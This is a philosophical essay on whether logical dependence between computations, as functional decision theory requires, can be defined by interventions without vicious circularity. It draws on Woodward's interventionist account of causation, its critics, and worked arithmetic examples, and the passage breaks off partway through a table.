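# Is it circular to define logical dependence between computations by interventions?

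## Interventions, causal models and computations that agree

Logical dependence is a supposed relation between computations in which the output of one depends on the output of another for logical rather than physical reasons. Suppose two unconnected pocket calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, each compute 7 × 13 and show 91. If an engineer rewires the Paris calculator's display to show 93, the Tokyo calculator still shows 91. But suppose instead that nobody rewires either calculator and 7 × 13 is 93. Then it seems both would show 93, because both work properly and compute that product.

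The thought about the engineer is an ordinary causal one. On interventionist theories of causation, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to one variable that affects others, if at all, only through that variable. Rewiring the Paris display is an intervention on that display, and it leaves the Tokyo display at 91, so the Paris display does not cause the Tokyo one. The thought about 7 × 13 also supposes a change and traces what else would change, but no engineer can carry out that change. Anyone who defines logical dependence by interventions has to say what the change would be, and it is not obvious that they can do so without already assuming the dependence.

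### Why a theory of choice needs the relation

Some decision theorists want to act on the thought about 7 × 13. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that a rational agent should ask, "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" The older causal decision theory has the agent ask which physical act causes the best outcome.

The two questions have different answers in a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her exact psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist reasons that her choice cannot affect her twin's, and that defecting pays her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. So she defects, her twin does too, and each gets $1,000. A functional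 decision theorist reasons that she and her twin are going through the same reasoning. If it ends in cooperation, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, so she cooperates.

These cases parallel the two calculators. A muscle spasm that made the agent press the wrong button would be like the rewired display, and would not affect the other computation. A different result from the procedure itself would be like 7 × 13 coming out as 93. Soares and Levinstein (2017) sum this up with the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action" in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

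Functional decision theory needs a relation that, like causation, has a direction and separates the correlations that matter from those that don't. Evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to pick whichever act would be the best news, recommends cooperating with a twin simply because the twins' choices are correlated. Yudkowsky and Soares think this approach counts correlations that shouldn't matter. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Taking up smoking is bad news because it is evidence of the lesion, so an agent who follows evidential decision theory needlessly gives up a harmless pleasure (some refined versions of the theory avoid this). Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the Paris calculator had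 been green, the Tokyo one would not have been green as a result.

Ordinary causation through a shared past can't account for the agreement between computations either. Most calculators on Earth have a common history if traced back far enough. But Yudkowsky and Soares imagine finding two calculators on different sides of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Those would also agree, and no event in the past of both would explain why.

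Functional decision theory seems to require logical interventions, which means setting the output of a fixed computation to a different value and working out what follows. The premise of such an intervention is impossible. A fixed computation is a program run on given inputs, and its output has only one logically possible value. The product 7 × 13 is a fixed computation, and so is a deterministic agent's decision procedure on a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that if the procedure outputs "cooperate" on some input, there is no possible world in which it outputs "defect" on that input. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* notes that an agent who knows what her source code returns, and imagines it returning something else, is imagining a logically incoherent world.

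Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. The comparison is of limited help because a mathematician exploring a conjecture does not know which side is the contradiction, whereas everybody knows what 7 × 13 is, and an agent may know what her procedure returns. Soares and Levinstein concede that there is no full theory of such suppositions yet. A later post, *Operationalizing FDT*, still lists defining a logical version of the intervention operator as work to be done.

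### Causal models and what it is to set a variable

A variable is anything that can take one of several values, such as a temperature, or whether a patient recovers. A causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each, giving its value from the values of other variables. Here is a model with two:

X = 3

Y = 2X + 1

Running the model means starting with the variables that depend on no others and working forward, which gives X = 3 and Y = 7. A setting intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Setting X to 5 changes Y to 11. Setting Y to 11 leaves X at 3, because the intervention replaces the only equation that connected them. So in this model, X causes Y, but Y does not cause X.

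Setting a variable differs from learning its value. Someone who only learned that Y was 11, with the second equation still in force, would infer that X was 5. In the standard example, a barometer's reading is a good guide to whether a storm is coming, but turning the needle by hand does not cause a storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did more than anyone to develop this framework, writes do(X = 5) for setting X to 5, to distinguish it from observing that X is 5.

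The equations in a causal model therefore carry more information than their solutions do. *Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has an example that can be shown with numbers. Let Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y. Substituting 2X for Y gives Z = 7X, so a second model, with Y = 2X and Z = 7X, has the same solutions for every value of X. If X is 1, both models give Y = 2 and Z = 7. If we then intervene to set Y to 10, Z rises to 31 in the first model but stays at 7 in the second. We couldn't tell the models apart by observing the system without intervening, but Y causes Z only in the first.

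Causal models apply readily to computations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate compares the first two inputs and gives 1 if they match, another does the same for the last two, and a final gate compares their outputs in the same way. With every input at 0, all three gates give 1. If someone holds the second gate at 0, the final gate gives 0, even though the inputs haven't changed. This is an ordinary causal claim about a computation, since a gate is part of a device and someone could clamp it.

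The calculators need three variables: P for the product, and one for each display.

P = 91

Paris = P

Tokyo = P

Setting Paris to 93 leaves Tokyo at 91, while setting P to 93 changes both displays. This three-line model therefore captures both thoughts about the calculators. But P, unlike a gate in a circuit, stands for the value of a multiplication, and somebody had to decide to include it in the model, with arrows running from it to the displays and none running back. Yudkowsky and Soares model their decision problems in the same way, with a variable for the output of the agent's decision function and a graph of dependences that they take as given.

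### Woodward's four conditions in a drug trial

A setting intervention changes equations. An experimenter needs to know which changes in the world count as interventions, and Woodward's conditions M1 to M4 are one answer. They specify when I is an intervention on a variable X with respect to a second variable Y. In a drug trial, for example, X is whether a patient takes the drug, Y is whether the patient recovers, and I is the experimenter's procedure of tossing a coin for each patient to decide who is given the drug.

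- M1: I must be the only cause of X. The coin alone has to settle who takes the drug. A patient who loses the toss but gets the drug from a cousin breaks this condition, and so does one who wins it and hides the pills.
- M2: I must not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. The placebo effect is the classic breach. Suppose that the drug is useless, but that patients who receive a pill from a doctor expect to get better, and the expectation speeds their recovery. Handing out the drug then raises the recovery rate, though the drug itself has cured no one. The usual remedy is to give the other patients a dummy pill, so that both groups have the same expectations.
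- M3: I must not itself have a cause that affects Y by a route bypassing X. If a doctor chooses who gets the drug, and she favours the fitter patients, then fitness lies behind both the treatment and the recovery. The coin is there to prevent this.
- M4: I must leave the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those on the path that runs from I through X to Y. The drug may bring down a patient's fever, if that is how it works, but it had better not come with a change of diet. A hospital that moves the treated patients to a quieter ward breaks M4 (and M2 as well, since the ward is another route to recovery).

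Woodward deliberately uses the word "cause" in all four conditions. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price had tried to avoid it by defining a cause as something that a free agent could use as a means to bring about its effect. They argued that this definition would not be circular, because people know what it is to act before they have any general notion of causation. Woodward uses the placebo case, among others, against them. The experimenter who hands out the useless drug acts freely, and recovery follows more often, but the drug does not cause it. To rule this case out, the definition has to add that the act must not cause recovery by another route, which again uses the word "cause".

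### Does an intervention have to be possible?

On Pearl's definition, we make a setting intervention by replacing an equation and calculating what follows, even if nothing could bring the intervention about. Woodward contrasts this with a possibility-constrained intervention, which must be coherently describable and for which there must be a determinate answer to what would follow.

An intervention can be possible in Woodward's sense without being physically possible. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but there may be no physical way to change the moon's pull that meets M1 to M4, because a body massive enough to move the moon might well act on the tides itself, which would violate M2. Woodward still accepts the causal claim, because Newton's theory clearly determines what would happen to the tides if only the moon's pull were different. His requirement does exclude interventions on a variable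 with the values "kitten" and "lizard", in a model whose equation makes kittens warm-blooded and lizards cold-blooded. A setting intervention can change this variable, which implies that being a kitten causes warm blood. A possibility-constrained intervention cannot, since nobody has a coherent idea of the same animal changing from a kitten into a lizard. Woodward admits that some readers will think the verdict from setting interventions is right, and that the relevant notion of possibility is less clear than one would like.

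Setting interventions have their own weakness, which is that they give the right answer only if each equation already expresses an effect in terms of its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* credit this point to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. If we write the tides as a function of the moon's pull, changing the pull changes the tides. But we can equally write the pull as a function of the tides and other relevant factors. Setting the tides to a new value then changes the moon's pull, which is absurd as a causal claim. The same thing happens in the two-equation model above if we replace Y = 2X + 1 with X = (Y − 1)/2, because setting Y to 11 then makes X equal to 5.

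Each kind of intervention runs into trouble when 7 × 13 replaces the moon. We can easily set P to 93, but we could as easily write P = Paris, and then the engineer with the screwdriver would change the multiplication table. Requiring interventions to be possible would rule that out, but it may rule out too much, because it is unclear whether 7 × 13 being 93 can be coherently described. Adding thirteen sevens gives 91, so one of the additions would have to go differently, and nothing determines which. It is also unclear what else would follow. Since 7 × 14 is 7 × 13 plus 7, it might become 100, or it might stay at 98, in which case 93 + 7 would be 98.

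### The objection

The objection to defining logical dependence by interventions has two parts, and one of them concerns what an intervention is. Critics of interventionism have long complained that to manipulate X is to cause it to change, so that the definition of causation uses the notion it is meant to define. Woodward thinks that they understate their case. An intervention has to cause the change in X, and it has to meet several other causal conditions too. (He nevertheless denies that this is vicious, on the ground that M1 to M4 never mention whether X causes Y.)

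On the corresponding definition for computations, one computation depends logically on another if some logical intervention on the second would change the output of the first. A logical intervention on 7 × 13 must then affect the Tokyo display, if at all, only through 7 × 13. No physical process can alter the product, so "through" must refer to routes of logical dependence, and the definition uses the term it is meant to define. A drug researcher in the same position can at least run the trial and count the recoveries, but there is no trial to run on 7 × 13. Claims about the results of a logical intervention must therefore have some other basis, and the objector suspects that it is prior opinions about what depends logically on what.

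The other part of the objection is that causal models do not come with rules for choosing their variables, which is already a problem for physical causes. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's theory lacks effective constraints on which variables to use, and that its verdicts on which explanations are best go wrong as a result. The question is even less settled for computation. *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation (2026)* notes that there is typically no formal framework for asking what would have happened if one step of a computation had been different. Geiger and colleagues think that most familiar computational models can become causal models, given "some way to carve the model into natural causal variables" and a suitable notion of intervention. For a Turing machine, an idealised computer that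 reads and writes symbols on a tape, they take the cells of the tape as variables, and an intervention holds a cell at some symbol. That choice is sensible for a machine with a tape, but it is much less clear what the corresponding choice would be for the products themselves.

Take a program of three lines:

a = 7 × 13

b = 13 × 7

print a − b

The program prints 0. If a programmer uses a debugger to pause it after the first line and change a to 93, it prints 2. That is an ordinary intervention on memory. Now suppose a logical intervention makes the product 7 × 13 itself equal 93. If 13 × 7 is a separate computation that can stay at 91, the program prints 2. If the two are one computation in different notation, or if one depends logically on the other, b also becomes 93 and the program prints 0. We may already need to know how the two products are logically related to say whether one can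 be 93 while the other is 91, but logical interventions were supposed to reveal that kind of fact.

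## Testing a definition of causation for vicious circularity

A circular definition can still be useful. Someone who doesn't know the word "spouse" can learn it from "a husband or wife", even if the same dictionary defines a husband as a male spouse. Circularity is vicious only when it stops a definition from serving its purpose, and a definition can have several purposes. In *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, Gijsbers and de Bruin (2013) distinguish three complaints about Woodward's definition of causation, each of which yields a test. This report adds a new test, for uniqueness.

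- Reduction: does the definition use causal terms?
- Same relation: must we already know whether X causes Y to tell that something is an intervention on X with respect to Y?
- Starting point: can someone who has no causal knowledge gain any?
- Uniqueness: do the definition and the non-causal facts single out one relation, or do rivals also fit?

The barometer can illustrate all of them. When air pressure falls, the barometer needle falls and a storm usually follows. On Woodward's definition, the needle causes storms if some possible intervention on it that meets conditions M1 to M4 would change whether a storm comes. An obvious candidate is to toss a coin every morning and turn the needle by hand to "storm" or "fair" according to the result.

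### Reduction

Woodward's definition fails the reduction test because it uses the notion of cause. M1, for example, requires the coin toss to be the only cause of the needle's position. Woodward concedes this and doubts that any definition of causation can pass the test.

Some reductive definitions handle the barometer well. In 1970 the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed, roughly, that one event causes another if it comes earlier, makes the other more probable, and no third factor accounts for the connection. A falling needle comes before the storm and makes it more probable. But among days with the same air pressure, the chance of a storm is the same whatever the needle's position, so the needle is not a cause. This reasoning uses no causal terms. However, Baumgartner notes in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention* that the definition misses causes that make their effects less probable.

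Repairing a definition of causation tends to bring causal terms back into it. Reutlinger (2011), in *Is Non-Reductive Conceptual Analysis a Meta-Philosophical Problem for Theories of Causation?*, gives an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Suppose that smoking causes lung cancer and exercise prevents it. If smokers exercise much more than other people, they may get no more cancer than anyone else. To see the effect of smoking, we have to compare people who exercise the same amount and, in general, hold the other causes of cancer fixed. Cartwright therefore includes "other causes" in her definition.

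Reutlinger thinks philosophers should be content with a non-reductive definition of causation. He would prefer a reductive one if it captured scientists' causal claims and distinguished causal structures equally well, but he thinks the best-known one, David Lewis's, does worse. He also points out that philosophers accept non-reductive definitions of other things. On one account, for example, to hope for something is to want it and believe it is possible, without knowing that it is so. This explains one mental state in terms of others, and few people object. His weaker argument is that "cause" and "intervention" differ in meaning, so a definition linking them cannot be trivial. That is true, but a non-trivial definition can still be useless to someone who understands neither word.

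Woodward holds that the circularity has only one drawback, which is that his theory doesn't reduce causation to something non-causal. As evidence that the theory still has content, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article lists verdicts that adherents of other theories reject. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, Woodward counts the failure as a cause, because an intervention that made the gardener water the plant would have saved it. On a theory that requires a continuous physical process from cause to effect, the failure is not a cause, because no such process connects it to the plant's death. Baumgartner, otherwise a critic, agrees that the definition is not empty and adds a more surprising consequence. Suppose that a mental state depends on a brain state so that nobody can change the first without changing the second. If the brain state also affects action by a route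 that bypasses the mental state, no change to the mental state meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention, so on his definition mental states never cause actions.

Woodward's other reply is that there are several causal notions, and that interventions can define one of them with the help of another. Here is an example with numbers:

Z = 2X

Y = 6X − 3Z

Setting X to any value leaves Y at 0, because the two routes from X to Y cancel, so in one sense X does not cause Y. But if we hold Z at 0 by a separate intervention and raise X from 0 to 1, Y rises from 0 to 6. Woodward calls X a direct cause of Y but not a total cause. Geneticists use the same procedure when they suspect that a backup gene takes over whenever they switch off the main one. They hold the backup inactive while they vary the main gene. Someone with only a rough idea of causation could learn the difference between direct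 and total causes from Woodward, and a viciously circular definition could not teach them that.

### Same relation

Suppose a sailor believes that barometers cause storms and a meteorologist does not. They can still agree on whether the coin and the hand make up an intervention on the needle with respect to storms. This requires them to agree that the hand alone settles where the needle points, that the hand doesn't affect the weather except through the needle, and that the air pressure doesn't influence the coin. None of these claims is about whether the needle causes storms, so they can run the trial, and its result can show that the sailor is wrong. Woodward thinks that some such account of interventions must be available, because people learn about causes from experiments. They couldn't if they had to know an experiment's result to know that they had carried it out.

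It is possible to fail this test. Pearl's setting intervention on the needle has to leave intact any mechanism by which the needle affects storms, so we would have to know whether there was such a mechanism to know that we had left it alone. Woodward raises this as an obvious worry for anyone who wants to define causation by Pearl's interventions, and it is one of his reasons for preferring M1 to M4. (Pearl himself takes causal mechanisms as given.)

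Two phrases in Woodward's conditions could reintroduce the same problem. M2 forbids the intervention from affecting Y by a "route that does not go through" X. The sailor and the meteorologist can check this without knowing where the routes through X lead, although the phrase seems to require that knowledge. They clamp the needle, have the hand push against the clamp on some mornings and not on others, and see whether the pushing makes any difference to the storms. The hand has a route to the storms that bypasses the needle if and only if the pushing makes a difference, whether or not the needle affects storms.

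M4 is harder to check. It requires the intervention to leave the other causes of Y unchanged, "except those that are on the directed path" from the intervention through X to Y. Suppose that the air becomes more humid whenever the hand turns the needle to "storm", and that humidity helps to cause storms. If the hand raises the humidity by some route other than the needle (perhaps the experimenter boils a kettle each time), the trial violates M4. If the needle raises the humidity, the humidity is on the path and M4 allows the change, but then the needle also helps to cause storms, barring some cancelling effect. So in this case we cannot tell that the trial meets M4 without more or less knowing whether the needle causes storms, which is what the trial was supposed to settle.

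The clamp helps here too. If the humidity still rises when the hand pushes against a clamped needle, the hand affects the humidity independently of the needle. M4 then requires that, when X is held fixed, the intervention not change anything that still makes a difference to Y. This wording doesn't mention a path from X to Y. Someone who checks this condition may find out early that X causes Y, but only by combining two other facts, that X affects the humidity and that the humidity affects Y. Often the check doesn't require knowing those facts. A researcher who tosses a coin to decide who gets a drug need not know what the drug does to a fever, only that the coin doesn't affect the fever in any other way.

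Woodward's definition therefore passes the test, although a few critics, including Henk de Regt and Michael Strevens, still call it circular. But the clamp is an intervention on the needle, and before relying on it we need to answer a new causal question, about whether the clamp affects the storms other than through the needle.

### Starting point

Baumgartner argues that such questions never end. Before the trial can show anything about the needle, we need to know that the hand moves the needle. On Woodward's definition, this means some intervention on the hand would change the needle's position. The coin toss can be such an intervention only if it causes the hand to move, which takes an intervention on the coin toss, and so on. Checking for a bypassing route starts another series, from the clamp to whatever sets the clamp, and so on. Someone who relied on the definition alone could never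 establish in a finite number of steps that anything causes anything else.

Woodward replies that we already know that some things are interventions, such as the coin tosses in randomised trials. Baumgartner agrees that we know this and asks how. If we know it by applying the definition, the series starts again. We might instead rely on a rule of thumb, as a buyer uses price to judge whether a ring is gold. But price is a good guide only because chemists can analyse some rings and confirm that the expensive ones are gold. Nobody has completed the corresponding analysis for even one intervention, so nobody can have confirmed that any rule of thumb identifies interventions. Baumgartner concludes that people who are sure that coin tosses are interventions do not understand causation in Woodward's way. In the later paper *Identifying intervention variables*, Baumgartner and Drouet turn to statistical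 methods and find that these too identify interventions only under further conditions.

A researcher could also just assume that something is an intervention and see what follows. Baumgartner objects that different assumptions lead to different conclusions. His example has four variables, but the barometer shows the same thing with three. Suppose all we know is that the needle and the storms go together, and that they cease to do so among days with the same air pressure. There are three possibilities:

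- The pressure moves the needle and brings the storms.
- The needle changes the pressure, which brings the storms.
- The storms change the pressure, which moves the needle.

If the sailor assumes that the needle is an intervention on the pressure, he can validly infer that the needle brings the storms. Someone who assumes that storms are interventions on the pressure can just as validly infer that storms move the needle. To choose between these inferences, we would have to know which assumption, if either, is true.

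Woodward accepts that nobody can get causal knowledge from his definition without having some already. He thinks the same holds for every method of causal inference, and he can quote Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out". Gijsbers and de Bruin agree that this may leave him with a correct account of what "cause" means. They compare it to defining a law as a rule enacted by the legislature, and the legislature as the body that the laws authorise to enact them. The definition may be right, but it won't help anyone identify the first law. They call this a problem of genesis. People have causal knowledge, so they must have got it somewhere, and Woodward's theory doesn't explain where.

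Their solution is that people begin with a simpler, action-based notion of causation like Menzies and Price's, and later outgrow it. Imagine someone who has noticed that apples fall when he kicks a tree and that the sun sets when he yawns. He has kicked trees only in the morning, when he was hungry, and yawned only after a long day. He then tries kicking trees at random times and stifling his yawns, and finds that apples still fall and the sun still sets. This gives him good reason to think that kicking brings down apples and that yawning doesn't make the sun set, and he needed no causal knowledge to find this out. He could test the barometer the same way, by turning the needle whenever he felt like it.

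This works because our actions rarely share a cause with the events that seem to result from them, especially when we break our habits. Sunrise may both get someone out of bed and start the birds singing, but if he gets up at midnight, the birds stay quiet. Gijsbers and de Bruin imagine an exception, in which a neuroscientist monitors your brain and sounds a beep whenever you are about to raise your hand, so you come to think that raising your hand causes the beep. Such cases happen to be rare in our world, but the meaning of "cause" doesn't guarantee that.

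The simpler notion applies only to actions. A person who pulls a branch to bring down an apple wants to say that his pulling moves the branch and that the branch's movement loosens the apple, but the branch's movement is not an action. If he counts every correlation in nature as causation, he will think that barometers cause storms. He needs changes that are as independent of their surroundings as his own whims are, and Woodward's conditions describe them. Gijsbers and de Bruin therefore reject Baumgartner's comparison with the gold ring. On their account, people had the experience of acting first, and did not adopt it as a rule of thumb for detecting interventions. They adopted the more general notion because it kept most of what they had learned from acting and let them learn more. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, goes further and argues that the agency theory he proposed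 with Menzies was never as different from Woodward's as Woodward supposes.

The evidence from child development fits this account fairly well. Gijsbers and de Bruin cite studies suggesting that babies connect their own actions with the effects at about nine months. Sommerville and colleagues trained ten-month-olds to pull a cane to get a toy, and these babies were quicker to understand someone else doing it than babies who had only watched. Children come to understand causes that are not actions later. Bonawitz and colleagues found that two-year-olds who have seen one event predict another do not spontaneously try to bring about the second by producing the first, unless a person started the sequence, the objects touched, or an adult described what happened in causal language. Children from about three years old do try without these cues. Leslie and Keeble's finding that six-month-olds already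 respond to whether one moving shape appears to launch another fits less neatly. Gijsbers and de Bruin count this as perceiving a pattern in space and time, but it could equally be a sign that babies perceive causes before they know their own powers. The order in which children acquire two abilities also doesn't prove that one grows out of the other. To answer Baumgartner, though, it is enough to show that a person could get started in this way, and the example of the apples and the yawns seems to do that.

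### Uniqueness

Even if someone has a way to start applying a definition, more than one answer might satisfy it. After a coup, two assemblies may each claim to be the legislature and cite their own body of laws as authorising them. Both bodies of law fit the definition of a law as a rule made by the legislature. The question for Woodward is whether two incompatible sets of causal claims could satisfy his definition in the same way.

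Suppose the sailor and the meteorologist run their trial and find that storms are no more common when the needle is turned to "storm". The sailor replies that turning the needle to "storm" would have brought a storm if the hand turning it had not also prevented one. If he is right, the hand affects the weather other than through the needle, so the trial violates M2 and proves nothing. Storms also came on low-pressure days when the hand had turned the needle to "fair", so he adds that the hand brings storms on those days. Each of them uses his own causal beliefs to decide what counts as an intervention, so the sailor's beliefs satisfy Woodward's definition as well as the meteorologist's do.

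If hands interfere with the weather, the meteorologist can move the needle with a magnet instead. If this doesn't affect the storms either, the sailor has to say that magnets also interfere, and then say the same of a draught and a broken spring. He has to assume that each of these cancels the needle's effect exactly, and does so differently depending on the air pressure. He can always add more assumptions like these, so no finite number of trials can rule out all but one set of causal claims. But the same is true of any scientific theory whose defenders are willing to add enough assumptions, so physical causation passes the uniqueness test about as well as anything in science does.

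The definition passes the test only relative to a choice of variables. Woodward's principle, as Baumgartner quotes it, is "No causal difference without a difference in manipulability relations", and he applies it after the variables have been chosen. Within one set of variables, interventions can separate models that agree on every observation, as setting Y to 10 separated the two models in the previous section. This doesn't settle which set to use. Eberhardt's *Green and grue causal variables* builds on a result by Peter Spirtes, who showed that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that neither is the correct one.

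### Replacing interventions with small miracles

If the word "intervention" makes the definition circular, one remedy is to define causation without it. Lewis asks what would have happened if the needle had not fallen. He considers a possible world that matches ours until just before the needle fell. Then a small miracle, a slight, local violation of the laws of nature, keeps the needle up, and afterwards the usual laws apply. In that world the pressure still falls and the storm still comes, so the needle's fall did not cause the storm. Lewis describes the miracle by its size, place and time, without causal terms.

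Woodward gives counterexamples to Lewis's account of causation. In one of them, adapted here to the weather, a town has a thousand barometers, and all their needles fall with the pressure before a storm. Lewis's first priority in judging what would have happened if none of the needles had fallen is to avoid large miracles. Holding up each needle separately would take a thousand small miracles, which add up to a large one. Stopping the pressure from falling would take only one small miracle, and then there would be no storm. Lewis's account therefore wrongly implies that the needles together caused the storm.

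In the other counterexample, a driver is in the left lane when her exit appears on the right, so she misses it. Being in the left lane made her late. But if a miracle suddenly put her car in the right lane at that moment, other drivers might swerve or her car might hit one of them, and she might miss the exit anyway. Woodward's conditions exclude such side effects because they can make her late by a route that bypasses her choice of lane.

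Glynn (2013), in *Of Miracles and Interventions*, argues that Lewis's approach can deal with both cases without causal terms. In an earlier draft, Glynn stipulates which miracles to consider. For the barometers, each needle gets its own small miracle, however many there are. For the driver, one miracle moves the car at the time in question, and further small miracles preserve some later facts, such as that nobody swerved and nothing collided. The lane made her late if, with the car moved and some set of actual events and absences preserved, she would have been on time. Other cases also require preserving facts. If one gunman shoots a victim and a second would have fired had the first held back, the victim would have died either way, so to count the first shot as a cause, we need to preserve the fact that the second gunman didn't fire. Glynn's stipulation rules out effects that come before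 their causes, which Lewis had wanted to leave open, but Glynn thinks this drawback may be acceptable.

Reutlinger had defended Woodward against the charge of vicious circularity, but in *Getting Rid of Interventions* (2012) he argues that if an intervention need only be logically possible, it contributes nothing to the meaning of causal claims, and Woodward's theory collapses into a theory of what would have happened otherwise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, Woodward answers that proposals to do without interventions do not reproduce all of his verdicts. For example, if we may set any variable by a miracle, being a kitten counts as a cause of having warm blood. He also doubts that anyone can say where to put the miracles without causal information. But for the needle and the driver, Glynn puts them at the time of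 the supposed cause and at the times of the events to be preserved. Woodward's doubt carries more weight for a large model with many routes, where we need to know which variables lie on which route.

If Glynn is right, a definition of physical causation can pass even the reduction test. No similar definition is available for dependence on 7 × 13. Lewis counts every conditional with an impossible antecedent as true, so on his account it is true both that the Tokyo calculator would show 93 if 7 × 13 were 93 and that it would still show 91.

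### What experiments contribute

The sailor and the meteorologist can keep the same log of their trial, recording how the coin fell, where the needle pointed and whether there was a storm. Their beliefs about causes affect how they design and interpret the trial, but not what they write in the log. If storms had come whenever the coin sent the needle to "storm", and only then, the meteorologist rather than the sailor would have had to explain the result away. She would have needed a new explanation for the magnet and another for the draught, since a defect in one way of moving the needle is unlikely to be a defect in all of them.

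This is the main reason the circle in Woodward's definition is tolerable. The definition relates causal claims to one another, and the log connects them all to events anyone can observe. If the trial gives an unexpected result, some causal belief about the needle or the hand has to change.

An intervention also doesn't have to be deliberate. If rust jams a barometer's needle at "fair" for a month and the storms come as usual, we learn what an experimenter would have learned by jamming it on purpose. *Intervention and Experiment* argues that some studies without any intervention deserve to be called experiments, and that, other things being equal, they are no worse as evidence. Even claims that nobody can test directly can be supported by testing the theory behind them elsewhere. We can't move the moon to see what the tides do, but the theory that predicts what would happen also predicts how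 a pendulum swings, which we can test by pushing one.

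## Rewriting the conditions on an intervention for fixed computations

The obvious way to define logical dependence by interventions is to replace "causes" with "logically determines" in Woodward's conditions M1 to M4. For the two calculators, X is the product 7 × 13, Y is the number on the Tokyo display, and I is whatever makes the product 93.

We can't avoid circularity by reading "logically determines" as entailment in a standard sense, because M1 could then never be met. Logicians often count one statement as entailing another if the second is true in every possible world where the first is true. Since 7 × 13 is 91 in every possible world, every statement entails that it is, including "The Tokyo calculator is pink". But M1 requires that only one thing determine the product. "Logically determines" therefore has to mean something more selective, which links the product to some facts and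 not to others, and that is logical dependence or something very like it. So the rewritten definition uses the notion it defines. Woodward's definition does too, and its circularity is tolerable, so circularity alone doesn't show that the rewritten definition is faulty.

### The four conditions applied to 7 × 13

M1 requires I to be the only thing that determines the product. In the barometer trial, the hand could turn the needle to "storm" or to "fair", and it was the same needle whatever moved it. A product differs in both respects. The sum of thirteen sevens determines 7 × 13, and that sum cannot vary. Someone could decree that "×" now stands for another operation, but this would only change what the symbol means, and both calculators would still show 91. We also identify a product by how we get it, so if something other than thirteen sevens fixed the number, it is unclear why the number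 would still be 7 × 13.

Pearl makes a related remark about physics, which Woodward quotes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article. He thinks causality disappears from a model that includes the whole universe, because nothing is left outside to do the manipulating. (Reutlinger disagrees, arguing that we can still imagine the universe in another state and calculate what the laws imply.) Arithmetic also has nothing outside it to do the manipulating, since anything that could bear on 7 × 13 is more arithmetic.

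Suppose, then, that I is a change elsewhere in arithmetic, such as making 7 × 10 equal 72. Long multiplication gives 7 × 13 as 7 × 10 plus 7 × 3, so the total would be 93 instead of 91. M2 requires that 7 × 10 not affect the Tokyo display by a route that bypasses 7 × 13. Whether there is such a route depends partly on how the calculator works. Suppose it multiplies in binary, adding 7 × 8, 7 × 4 and 7 × 1 (56 + 28 + 7). It never works out 7 × 10, so perhaps changing that value would make no difference to it. Or perhaps 7 × 10 couldn't be 72 unless 7 × 8 were different too, in which case there is a route to the display through 7 × 8.

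We settled this kind of question for the barometer by clamping the needle, pushing on it, and watching for storms. The corresponding test here would be to hold 7 × 13 at 91, change 7 × 10 to 72, and look at the display. We can only imagine doing that, and what we imagine the display showing will depend on what we already think it depends on.

M3 is no easier to meet. Under M3, nothing that determines I may also determine the display by a route that bypasses 7 × 13. But the rules of addition determine both 7 × 10 and 56 + 28 + 7. A drug researcher can remove shared causes by tossing a coin to decide who gets the drug, because the toss doesn't depend on how fit the patient is, but no product is independent of the rules of addition in this way.

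M4 requires that I not change anything else that determines the display, except what lies on the path from I through 7 × 13. This is easy to apply to the battery and the wiring, but not to 13 × 7 or the sum 56 + 28 + 7. If these depend on 7 × 13, they may be on the path, and M4 allows them to change; otherwise they have to stay at 91. We resolved the same difficulty about the humidity in the barometer trial by measuring the humidity with the needle clamped. That test doesn't help here, because 13 × 7 is 91 whatever we do. To apply M4, we need a list of what depends on 7 × 13, which the definition was supposed to provide.

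Dickson (2021), in *Mathematical Causation*, argues that mathematics constrains what people can do in a way that passes Woodward's test, and that this constraint is a kind of causation. In Dickson's example, a mother cannot share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by 3. One supporting example is the set whose only member is Socrates. If Socrates had not existed, neither would the set, and the only way to remove the set is to remove Socrates. However, Socrates might never have been born, so a variable for his existence has two possible values, whereas a variable for whether 23 is divisible by 3 has only one.

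Dickson also relies on the philosopher Alastair Wilson's idea of an "appropriate" model, and lets what is appropriate vary from case to case. In one of Wilson's examples, a wombat eats a plant that a kangaroo would otherwise have eaten. A model that omits the kangaroo is inappropriate because it implies that muzzling the wombat would save the plant. We could find out that this is wrong by muzzling the wombat, but we have no comparable way to find out that a model of arithmetic has omitted something.

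### Setting the product to 93

A setting intervention avoids the question of what could change the product, but it needs equations to work on, and there are many ways to write them. Let A be 7 × 13, B be 13 × 7 and C be 7 × 14. Here are three models, with the results of setting A to 93 in each:

| Equations | After setting A to 93 |
|---|---|
| A = 91, B = A, C = A + 7 | B = 93, C = 100 |
| A = 91, B = 91, C = 98 | B = 91, C = 98 |
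| C = 98, A = C − 7, B = A | B = 93, C = 98 |

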